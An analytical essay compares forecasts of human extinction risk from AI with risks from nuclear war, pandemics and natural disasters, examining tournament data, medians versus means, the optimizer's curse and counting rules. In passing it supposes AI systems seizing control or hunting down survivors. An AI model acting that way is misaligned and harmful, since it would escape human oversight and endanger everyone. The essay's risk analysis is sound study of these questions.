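Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if they were looking to support what they already believed.

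### The forecasts for each source

The table shows median probabilities by 2100, in percent. The figures for experts on each source come from specialists in that field, except for natural disasters, for which the tournament had no specialists. "Natural disasters" excludes disease.

| Source | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | 10 percent of humanity dies: superforecasters | 10 percent of humanity dies: experts |
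|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38 | 3 | 2.13 | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074 | 0.55 | 4 | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Natural disasters | 0.0043 | below 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sum of the non-AI sources | 0.09 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Total, as a separate question | 1 | 6 | 9.05 | 20 |

Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) gives the experts' estimate for a natural disaster killing a tenth of humanity as 0.09 percent. Extinction would require far more deaths, so their figure for it should be lower still and hardly affects the sum. The same blog post puts the experts' total for a catastrophe at 28.95 percent, but the table uses the organisers' figure of 20 percent, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

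The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI is more than four times the sum of their estimates for the other named sources, and the specialists' estimate is about twice the sum of theirs.

Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, but not on the ratio of AI to nuclear risk. Hadshar is therefore only half right that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on their size. Ord puts nuclear war at ten times the risk from natural disasters, and the superforecasters put it at seventeen times. But Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it about five times as dangerous. They disagree even more about engineered pandemics, which Ord considers 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters consider about a seventh as dangerous.

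Ord's broader definition of catastrophe accounts for part of the difference. But a broader definition should also raise the nuclear figure, and there is no obvious reason it would reverse the ranking of nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### The missing half a percentage point

The superforecasters' medians for all the named sources of extinction risk, including AI, add up to 0.47 percent. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent, so more than half of that total has no named source.

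The comparison depends on whether the other risks include the part of the total not assigned to any named source. The named sources other than AI add up to 0.09 percent, far below AI's 0.38 percent. But subtracting the AI estimate from the total of 1 percent leaves 0.62 percent for everything else, which is more than AI.

The forecasters may have believed in a large risk from other sources. The tournament had no separate extinction questions about climate change, nanotechnology or dangers that nobody has thought of, and Ord assigns the last more than 3 percent. But even with a complete list, subtracting the individual risks from the total would be unreliable, because medians, unlike means, don't generally add up. Forecasters also estimated the total in a separate question, which many probably answered with a round number, and the estimates for pathogens came from a survey that fewer people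 completed.

The forecasts for 2050 give another reason for doubt. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause by then at 0.3 percent, but AI at only 0.03 percent, nuclear weapons at 0.01 percent and natural disasters at 0.0014 percent. If the remainder were a considered estimate of other dangers, those dangers would total about 0.26 percent, more than eight times the risk from AI. Pathogens could explain very little of it, since the same group put them at only 0.012 percent even by 2100. It would be strange for people who rated every danger they were asked about so low to expect that much risk from other sources, though they may have.

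The individual answers can show how far the gap depends on using medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools the forecasts of all participants, including experts, and converts them into average yearly risks between 2023 and 2100.

| Source of extinction | Median, percent per year | Mean, percent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.0287 | 0.165 |
| AI | 0.0129 | 0.120 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0013 | 0.0208 |
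| Natural disasters | 0.00006 | 0.0084 |
| The three sources as a share of the total | 50 percent | 90 percent |

The medians again leave half of the total unexplained. The means leave only a tenth, which also has to cover engineered pandemics, natural disease and climate change. Using means therefore closes most of the gap without adding any new source of risk. By the means, AI accounts for 73 percent of the total and everything else for 27 percent.

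But the means depend heavily on a few pessimists. The highest answer for extinction from any cause was 4.04 percent per year, which comes to 96 percent by the end of the century. The middle 90 percent of the answers for AI ran from about 1 in 80 million to 1 in 170 per year. The analysis also dropped answers of exactly zero, which 3 to 6 percent of participants gave, and the number of people who answered varied slightly by question.

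These means combine experts with superforecasters, so they don't give the superforecasters' own view. Still, they make it unreasonable to treat the missing half a point as a measured risk from unlisted sources.

Subtracting the experts' 3 percent for AI from their 6 percent total mixes the beliefs of different groups. Ezra Karger, who ran the research, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the total covers all the experts in the project. The AI figure comes only from AI specialists, and the 1 percent for engineered pathogens comes from biologists and others who work on biological risk.

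Specialists may also rate their own subject as more dangerous than outsiders do. Nuclear experts gave a 0.55 percent chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, while experts in other fields gave 0.19 percent. General experts on existential risk gave an even higher 0.7 percent, so specialists exaggerating the risks they know best doesn't fully explain the differences. The nuclear entry varies by a factor of nearly four depending on which group of experts is chosen.

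### Disasters that kill a tenth of humanity

AI no longer leads in the estimates for a less severe disaster. Superforecasters rate nuclear weapons alone as a greater risk than AI, and their estimates for the non-AI sources add up to 5.9 percent, nearly three times their figure for AI. Among the experts, the two figures are almost equal, at 12 and 11.9 percent.

Here the sum of the medians is closer to the median for the total. The superforecasters' figures for the five sources sum to 8 percent, and their separate answer for the total was 9.05 percent. The experts' figures sum to 24 percent, but their answer for the total was 20 percent. Humanity can survive one catastrophe of this size and then suffer another, so the sum counts some futures twice. If the risks are independent, this double counting explains less than half of the experts' 4-point excess. The rest may come from using medians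 or from adding the answers of different specialists.

Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely the forecasters thought a catastrophe was to cause human extinction. The estimate is rough because the ratio of two medians is not the same as the median of the forecasters' individual ratios.

| Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
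| AI | 18 percent | 25 percent |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9 percent | 7 percent |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3 percent | 33 percent |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2 percent | 1.2 percent |

The superforecasters thought that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. In their written arguments, they pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere, and that some people live in places nobody would target, such as the Arctic tundra or small Pacific islands. *The extinction tournament* suggests that AI ranks higher because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some forecasters replied that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places.

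The two groups' estimates for engineered pathogens differ by less than a factor of four for catastrophe but by a factor of a hundred for extinction, so they disagree mostly about whether such a disease could reach and kill almost everyone. The same is true to a lesser degree for nuclear war, where their estimates differ twofold for catastrophe and sevenfold for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this may be because the groups disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

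Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting site, gave much higher estimates for a similar catastrophe. *The extinction tournament* reports that in the summer of 2022 they put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30 percent and of an AI catastrophe at 6 percent. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the figures were 38 and 15 percent. Subtracting the AI figure from the total is no more reliable here than elsewhere, but it leaves 24 percent for other causes in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023. The rise in the AI estimate is enough to account for the whole increase in the total, and the figure for other causes was still higher than the one for AI.

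The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 poll supports the same conclusion. Its AI estimates, 2.4 percent from superforecasters and 5 percent from AI experts, are each less than half the matching 2022 sum for the other sources. The two projects asked different people at different times, so these ratios are less reliable than those from the tournament alone.

### If powerful AI arrives early

The tournament's AI estimates also reflect the chance that highly capable AI won't be built in time to matter. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems can fully replace human labour. On this assumption, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the AI experts. For extinction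 by 2200, the superforecasters gave 3 percent and the AI experts 7 percent.

One percent is about eleven times the superforecasters' sum for the other named sources. But that sum might change too, because AI on that scale could make wars and engineered pandemics more or less likely, and nobody asked the forecasters about that effect. The conditional figures deserve some weight in any current use of the 2022 forecasts, because both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

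Both groups also said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers for reducing risk. The superforecasters chose this even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one.

The superforecasters answered differently when, after the tournament, they divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending. They gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI was underfunded at its current level, but not that it deserved more in total than nuclear risk. Their spending choices are therefore weak evidence about which risk they thought was larger.

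### Earlier sets of estimates

AI had no clear lead in 2008. That year, participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford gave their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 in an informal survey. Aird lists these medians:

- superintelligent AI, 5 percent
- weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5 percent
- the biggest engineered pandemic, 2 percent
- nuclear wars, 1 percent
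- the biggest nanotechnology accident, 0.5 percent
- the biggest natural pandemic, 0.05 percent
- nuclear terrorism, 0.03 percent.

The non-AI entries add up to 8.6 percent, well above the 5 percent for AI. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent, more than 5 points above the total for all the listed risks, including AI. The gap could come from other kinds of war and dangers nobody listed, or from the use of medians, as in the tournament.

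Nanotechnology accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 percentage points. Without it, the other risks total 3.1 percent, which is less than the figure for AI. By 2020 Ord had grouped nanotechnology with four other kinds of danger and given all five together 2 percent, and the tournament didn't ask about it. The people surveyed in 2008 had thought about these subjects more than most, yet the danger they ranked level with AI has nearly disappeared from later estimates, and the same could happen to a risk that looks large now.

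A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong covers twelve global risks and estimates the chance that each will cause extinction or a collapse without recovery within a hundred years. It gives AI a range of 0 to 10 percent. For the others, Aird lists 0.01 percent each for climate change and nanotechnology, 0.005 percent for nuclear war, and less than 0.001 percent each for pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Aird gives 0.0001 percent for synthetic biology, whereas Williams gives 0.01 percent. With either figure, these risks add up to about 0.03 percent. Almost any value in AI's range would exceed that total, but because the range includes zero, it doesn't establish that AI is the larger risk.

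Someone can reject almost all of Ord's numbers and still rank AI first. James Fodor's critical 2020 review of *The Precipice* put the risk from unaligned AI over the century at 0.05 percent, according to Aird, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 percent. (Hadshar lists Fodor's AI figure as 0.0005 percent, which is still higher than his pandemic figure.) The AI estimate covers only one route to catastrophe. Fodor stressed that neither number should be taken very seriously, and offered them mainly to show how strongly he disagreed with Ord.

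### The estimates side by side

The table includes only sets of estimates that give a total as well as separate figures for AI and other sources. All numbers are percentages. The column for named non-AI sources contains plain sums, which are at most about a third of a percentage point higher than if the risks were combined as independent. Ord estimated the residual directly. In the other rows, it is the total minus the named sources, so it has all the problems of subtracting medians.

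| Estimates and outcome | AI | Named non-AI | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 17 |
| Oxford survey of 2008, extinction by 2100 | 5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 19 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Superforecasters, death of 10 percent by 2100 | 2.13 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 9.05 |
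| Tournament experts, death of 10 percent by 2100 | 12 | 11.9 | −3.9 | 20 |

Counting only named sources, the risk from AI is higher than the other risks combined in Ord's estimates and in both of the tournament's extinction forecasts, but lower in the 2008 survey and in the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast. If the residual is counted as non-AI risk, AI and the other risks are equal at 3 percent each in the experts' extinction forecast, and the other risks exceed AI in the superforecasters' extinction forecast. Ord's other risks come within about a percentage point of AI. A probability can't be negative, so the negative residual in the last row is a good reason not to read much into the positive ones above it.

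The estimates differ far more in overall size than in the balance between AI and the other risks. The superforecasters' total for extinction is a sixth of the experts' and about a seventeenth of Ord's total for existential catastrophe. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so a forecaster's general optimism or pessimism affects the estimates for both AI and the other risks.

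A general tendency to give high or low estimates cancels out only if the AI figure and the total for the other risks come from the same people. Ord's 10 percent for AI is about 110 times the superforecasters' sum for the other named sources, while the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI is a fifteenth of Ord's sum for those sources. Taking the two figures from different rows can therefore make AI look much larger or much smaller than the other risks combined.

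## How far can the methods of estimation distort the comparison?

Errors in the estimation methods distort the comparison between AI and the other risks when they affect one side more than the other. Researchers can introduce these errors when they choose a method for each risk, rank or list the results, word the questions, or combine the answers of people who disagree.

### Different methods for different risks

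In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They distinguished ten methods and rated each from "very low" to "high" on its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily small research groups could use it, and how useful its results would be for policy. The ratings are informal judgments. The table gives those for rigour and treatment of uncertainty.

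| Method | Rigour | Treatment of uncertainty | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | Existential risk in general |
| Extrapolation from past events, simple models | Low | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space hazards, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Nuclear war, AI |
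| Bayesian networks (fault trees that allow for dependence) | Medium to high | High | None yet |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Existential risk in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general |
| Surveys weighted by skill | Low to medium | Low | None yet |
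| Structured group judgment | Medium to high | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk in general |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Existential risk in general |

About 45 percent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without referring directly to a model, data or an analytical argument. Estimates for asteroids, by contrast, could draw on astronomical models and a record of past impacts.

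Estimates can disagree even when they are based on data. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The difference in methods also affects the total less than the table suggests, because the three entries that make up nearly all of Ord's non-AI total are opinions, as the AI estimates are.

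Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods for AI, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and then answer again. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a similar method, but few participants changed their minds.

### The optimizer's curse

When people rank uncertain estimates, they tend to overestimate the top item, because an error in its favour helps put it there. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which the EA Forum quotes on its page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average.

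In June 2026 a blogger called titotal applied this to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The simulation has three steps:

- Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million. Each tenfold increase in danger makes a threat ten times rarer.
- Multiply each true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so that about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
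- Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare that estimate with its true probability.

Over thousands of runs, the evaluator overestimated the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000, typically putting its probability at about 1 in 100 when the truth was closer to 1 in a million. The factor was about 1,000 with ten threats and about a million with a thousand threats. When titotal made the evaluator underestimate every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the estimate for the top threat was still about ten times too high.

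A second test bears more directly on AI. Half of the threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude in their estimated risks, and half were "speculative", with errors of two. The true risks for both groups came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but it was really only a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. As titotal points out, someone who made those estimates but thought the AI figure much less certain could still reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater risk.

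### How large should the correction be?

The simulation depends heavily on the power law, under which only about one threat in a million has a true probability above 10 percent. A list of 100 threats therefore has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a threat. In the comments on titotal's post, Jack_S objected that the assumptions practically rule out large risks. An estimate can be 50,000 times too high only if the true probability is below 1 in 50,000, since no estimate can exceed 100 percent.

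In defence of the power law, titotal notes that earthquakes, war deaths, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one. But those power laws each describe small and large events of one kind, whereas the simulation compares different kinds of threat. If the argument is wrong, titotal expects this to be the reason.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with a prior, a starting belief about how common risks of each size are. If someone puts a threat at 10 percent, and such estimates are typically off by a factor of 100, the method weights each possible true probability by how common it is among threats and by how easily an error could turn it into 10 percent. The table shows the corrected estimates for three priors, each covering probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1.

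| Effect of a tenfold increase in danger | Average total risk from 100 threats | Median true risk | Mean true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer (titotal's assumption) | 0.016 percent | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| About three times rarer | 3.1 percent | 1 in 100,000 | 0.47 percent |
| Equally common | 99.8 percent | 1.6 percent | 12 percent |

The mean is the right figure to use as a probability, just as it is when adding uncertain risks, so on titotal's own assumptions the correction is large but much smaller than the median suggests. Those assumptions also imply that 100 threats together carry a risk of only 0.016 percent, so anyone who adopts them has already assumed that existential risk is tiny. The last prior is unreasonable in the other direction, since it implies that humanity would almost certainly not survive.

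The middle prior gives a total between the superforecasters' 1 percent and the experts' 6 percent. Under this prior, an estimate of 10 percent falls to about 0.5 percent if the typical error is a factor of 100, or to 4.5 percent if it is a factor of 10.

A longer list of threats tends to produce a higher top estimate, but once that estimate, its likely error and the prior are fixed, the number of threats doesn't affect this calculation. This weakens titotal's comparison with auctions, where sensible bidders offer less than they think an item is worth because winning shows that everyone else valued it less. The bidders are all valuing the same item, whereas a low estimate of the risk from asteroids provides little evidence about the risk from AI.

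The same correction would lower the large non-AI estimates. The next table applies the middle prior to Ord's human-made risks, treating each entry as a single threat and assuming that all have the same typical error. All figures are percentages.

| Source | Ord's estimate | Corrected, error of a factor of 10 | Corrected, error of a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.29 |
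| Unforeseen risks | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.29 |
| "Other" risks | 2 | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| Nuclear war, climate and other environmental damage | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Sum of the non-AI entries | 9.0 | 5.9 | 0.98 |

The correction reduces larger estimates by a greater proportion. The AI estimate therefore falls from slightly above the sum of the others to about three quarters of it with the smaller error, and to about half with the larger one. If the AI estimate is also less certain than the others, it should fall further. But two of the entries combine several dangers, so this prior fits them only roughly, and the original totals were so close that a small change could reverse their order.

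### Has the correction already happened?

The calculation assumes that published figures have not been adjusted for the rarity of extinction, but a careful forecaster may already have made that adjustment. Someone whose argument pointed to 30 percent might report 10 percent because most such arguments turn out to be wrong. Correcting that figure again would count the same doubt twice.

There is little sign that existential risk researchers make this adjustment systematically, even though no trials support their estimates of extinction risk. For comparison, titotal cites the charity evaluator GiveWell, which divided its estimate of the benefits of deworming by about eight because the evidence relied so heavily on one trial.

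Many AI estimates don't come from a ranking either. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers about AI without asking them to compare it with anything else, so the curse could not affect their answers directly. But surveys ask about AI partly because earlier thinkers ranked it highly. According to titotal, those thinkers may have overestimated it and passed the error on through a close-knit community. Jack_S replied that people with very different backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers in China, also came to take the danger seriously. Their agreement is good evidence to the extent that they reached it independently, but it is hard to establish how independent they were.

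Another commenter, dan.pandori, pointed out that in the default run the true risks spanned about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight. When titotal made the true risks more varied and the errors smaller, the median overestimate fell to a factor of a little over 100. Errors that forecasters share across all risks, such as general pessimism, would reduce the effect further, because they raise every estimate without changing the ranking.

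Extra scrutiny of the top threat should also help, though extinction risks can't be tested with repeated trials, which expose lucky results in medicine. Scrutiny has produced better arguments about AI risk, but it hasn't yet brought the estimates together. The sceptics and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project spent weeks on AI alone and ended more than a factor of 100 apart.

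### Longer lists and cautious answers

The non-AI total can also be too high because people often give the separate parts of an event more probability in total than the whole event, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) traces the idea to work by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994 and illustrates it with war. Someone might give a 10 percent chance of war within three years but, when asked about each year separately, say 5 percent every time. If the years are independent, those answers combine to about 14 percent.

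Most comparisons list AI as a single entry but split the other risks into many, so unpacking inflates the non-AI total. If unpacking had raised Ord's non-AI total by half to reach 8.7 percent, the total without it would be 5.8 percent. Estimating the risks from AI misuse, accidents, power-seeking and other routes separately could inflate the AI total in the same way.

The examples in Karger and colleagues' report concern wars, not extinction, but published forecasts allow a rough check. If unpacking strongly inflated estimates, the named risks should add up to more than the separate estimate for extinction from any cause. They add up to less in the 2008 Oxford survey and in both of the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts. They add up to more only in the experts' forecasts of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Unpacking could still have had an effect, because leaving out some causes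 lowers the sum and because medians don't add up reliably. But these comparisons give no reason to think that it has greatly inflated the non-AI totals.

Karger and colleagues note that people give too much weight to a chance near zero when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. In titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a hypothetical friend who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

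This kind of caution can add up quickly over a list of risks. Someone who refuses to go below 1 percent for any of ten independent dangers gets a total of at least 9.6 percent, almost equal to Ord's figure for AI, without any evidence that a single one is likely. The same caution barely affects an AI estimate that is already 10 percent.

### Percentages or odds?

The wording of a question can change the answers far more than unpacking seems to. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, it gave members of the same group examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, as titotal reports.

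That is a drop by a factor of 750,000. The survey changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the new format and how much from the examples. Probably neither answer reflects a stable belief.

The answers about AI fell almost as far, from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. The figure for AI was therefore two fifths of the total in the first survey and half of it in the second. These ratios of medians are only approximate, but they suggest that people's sense of how AI compares with other dangers may be much more stable than their sense of how likely any of them is. Comparing an AI estimate from one format with non-AI estimates from the other would be a serious mistake.

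### Combining forecasters who disagree

When forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, the method of combining them can decide which risk looks larger. Suppose five people give these percentages:

| | AI | All other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.001, 0.1, 3, 10, 50 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 12.6 | 2.5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root, and converting the result back to a probability. With this method, the other risks total more than twice the risk from AI, whereas with the arithmetic mean, the risk from AI is five times their total.

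The rules give different results mainly for AI, because the AI forecasts vary much more. The mean depends mostly on the person who said 50 percent. If they had said 95 percent, the mean would be 21.6 percent. The geometric mean depends just as strongly on the person who said 0.001 percent. If they had said one in a billion, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.13 percent, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. Neither person's change would affect the median.

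Each rule suits a different view of the disagreement. If exactly one of the five is right and we can't tell which, the mean is correct. If everyone has some useful information and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them, those errors cancel in the geometric mean. The geometric mean also has the advantage that when shared evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too.

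Pooling people's estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. Beard and colleagues warn that members of a close-knit research community influence one another, and that adding more people can then make the group less accurate. They also point out that when people estimate the probability of a catastrophe in steps, multiplying the median answers for the steps can give a very different result from the median of their overall answers.

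Analysts should use the same rule to combine estimates on both sides, but the choice of rule still affects the result. A mean tends to make the risk that people disagree about most, which is usually AI, look larger relative to the others.

### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Forecasters' past accuracy might show whose estimates to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

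Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to match or slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Part of the reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no change does well on such questions until one of the events happens. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a decade has an 82 percent chance of passing without one. After such a decade, someone who had called the disaster impossible would score better than someone who had given the correct probability.

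Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

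The experts did better on all four, which is some reason to give their views on AI more weight. However, the four outcomes are not independent evidence, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them.

A better understanding of technology doesn't explain why the experts generally predicted faster progress, either. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

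Faster AI progress makes dangerous systems more likely to arrive this century, which is a reason to raise the tournament's AI estimates. But it doesn't show how likely those systems are to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk, for AI or anything else. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the experts' 3 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is the better estimate of extinction risk from AI.

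### Are the AI probabilities any use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. An astronomer can use physics to work out what a large asteroid would do, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which someone might defend by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts.

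They argue that no practical record could justify trust in estimates of very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. The second forecaster might overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

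A test made up only of rare events would reveal the second forecaster's error much sooner. If 500 independent events each had a one-in-a-million chance, probably none would happen, but a forecaster who gave each a 1 percent chance should have been 99 percent sure that at least one would. Such tests could identify people who habitually overestimate small risks. They wouldn't show whether skill at judging other rare events, such as accidents, carries over to AI, which is the harder part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

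Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect overestimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report a figure from the upper part of their range. This last point is less damaging than it sounds because, as they acknowledge in a note, the rule rewards people for reporting the mean of the range they consider possible, and decision-makers need the mean.

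Their argument doesn't make the other risks look larger than the risk from AI. They treat asteroids as the exception among existential risks, because physics and observation allow a real estimate. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies have no better record of comparable cases than AI does. Someone who discards the AI estimate for this reason should discard most of the non-AI total too.

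Governments still have to decide how much to spend on each danger. Karger and colleagues point out that protecting institutions against every extreme risk would be extremely expensive, so someone has to set priorities, which requires estimating probabilities. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice that makes sense only if the risk is low or the available measures wouldn't help. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk were high.

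A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure would do as much harm as 100,000 deaths and would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills eight billion people by a tenth. The measure would be worth taking if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 8,000. It would therefore be justified under both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and Ord's estimate of 10 percent, even though Ord's is 26 times as high.

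Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the effect of the measure is as uncertain as the risk, and that some restrictions might make AI more dangerous. They also hold that a government must be able to justify burdensome limits on people's freedom to those who disagree, and that a forecaster's unexplained judgment can't provide that justification. This argument about legitimacy applies most strongly to coercive measures, such as banning the release of a model. It applies much less to paying for research or testing, where a government can act on a rough estimate and change course as it learns more.

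## How should a catastrophe in which AI plays a part be counted?

Comparing AI with the other risks assumes that each catastrophe can be counted under one or the other, but some would belong under both. A terrorist group might start a pandemic with an AI system's help. A race between two great powers to build advanced AI might lead to nuclear war. A dictator might use AI surveillance and AI-controlled weapons to stay in power permanently.

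Counting is difficult partly because the word "risk" is ambiguous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that people use it for an unwanted event, a cause of that event, and the event's probability. A nuclear war is an event and an AI race is a possible cause of such a war, so a list of risks that includes both may count the same war twice.

### Three counting rules

The first rule classifies a catastrophe by its final cause, meaning whatever kills people or makes the loss permanent. The pandemic counts as a pandemic and the war as a nuclear war. The dictatorship fits less well, since nobody has to die, but it would count as a political catastrophe. The second rule counts a catastrophe as an AI catastrophe if it would not have happened without AI. The third puts every case that involves both AI and another hazard into a joint category.

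The table shows the rules applied to invented probabilities, assuming that at most one of these catastrophes can happen and that the three mixed cases could not happen without AI.

| Catastrophe | Probability | By final cause | By whether it needed AI | With a joint category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control | 4 percent | AI | AI | AI |
| Pandemic made with AI help | 2 percent | Other | AI | Joint |
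| Nuclear war caused by an AI race | 1 percent | Other | AI | Joint |
| Permanent dictatorship that depends on AI | 1 percent | Other | AI | Joint |
| Disasters without AI | 4 percent | Other | Other | Other |
| **AI / other / joint** | | **4 / 8 / 0** | **8 / 4 / 0** | **4 / 4 / 4** |
| **Total** | **12 percent** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Under the first rule, the other risks add up to twice the risk from AI. The second rule reverses this ratio. The total is 12 percent under both rules because each rule counts every catastrophe once.

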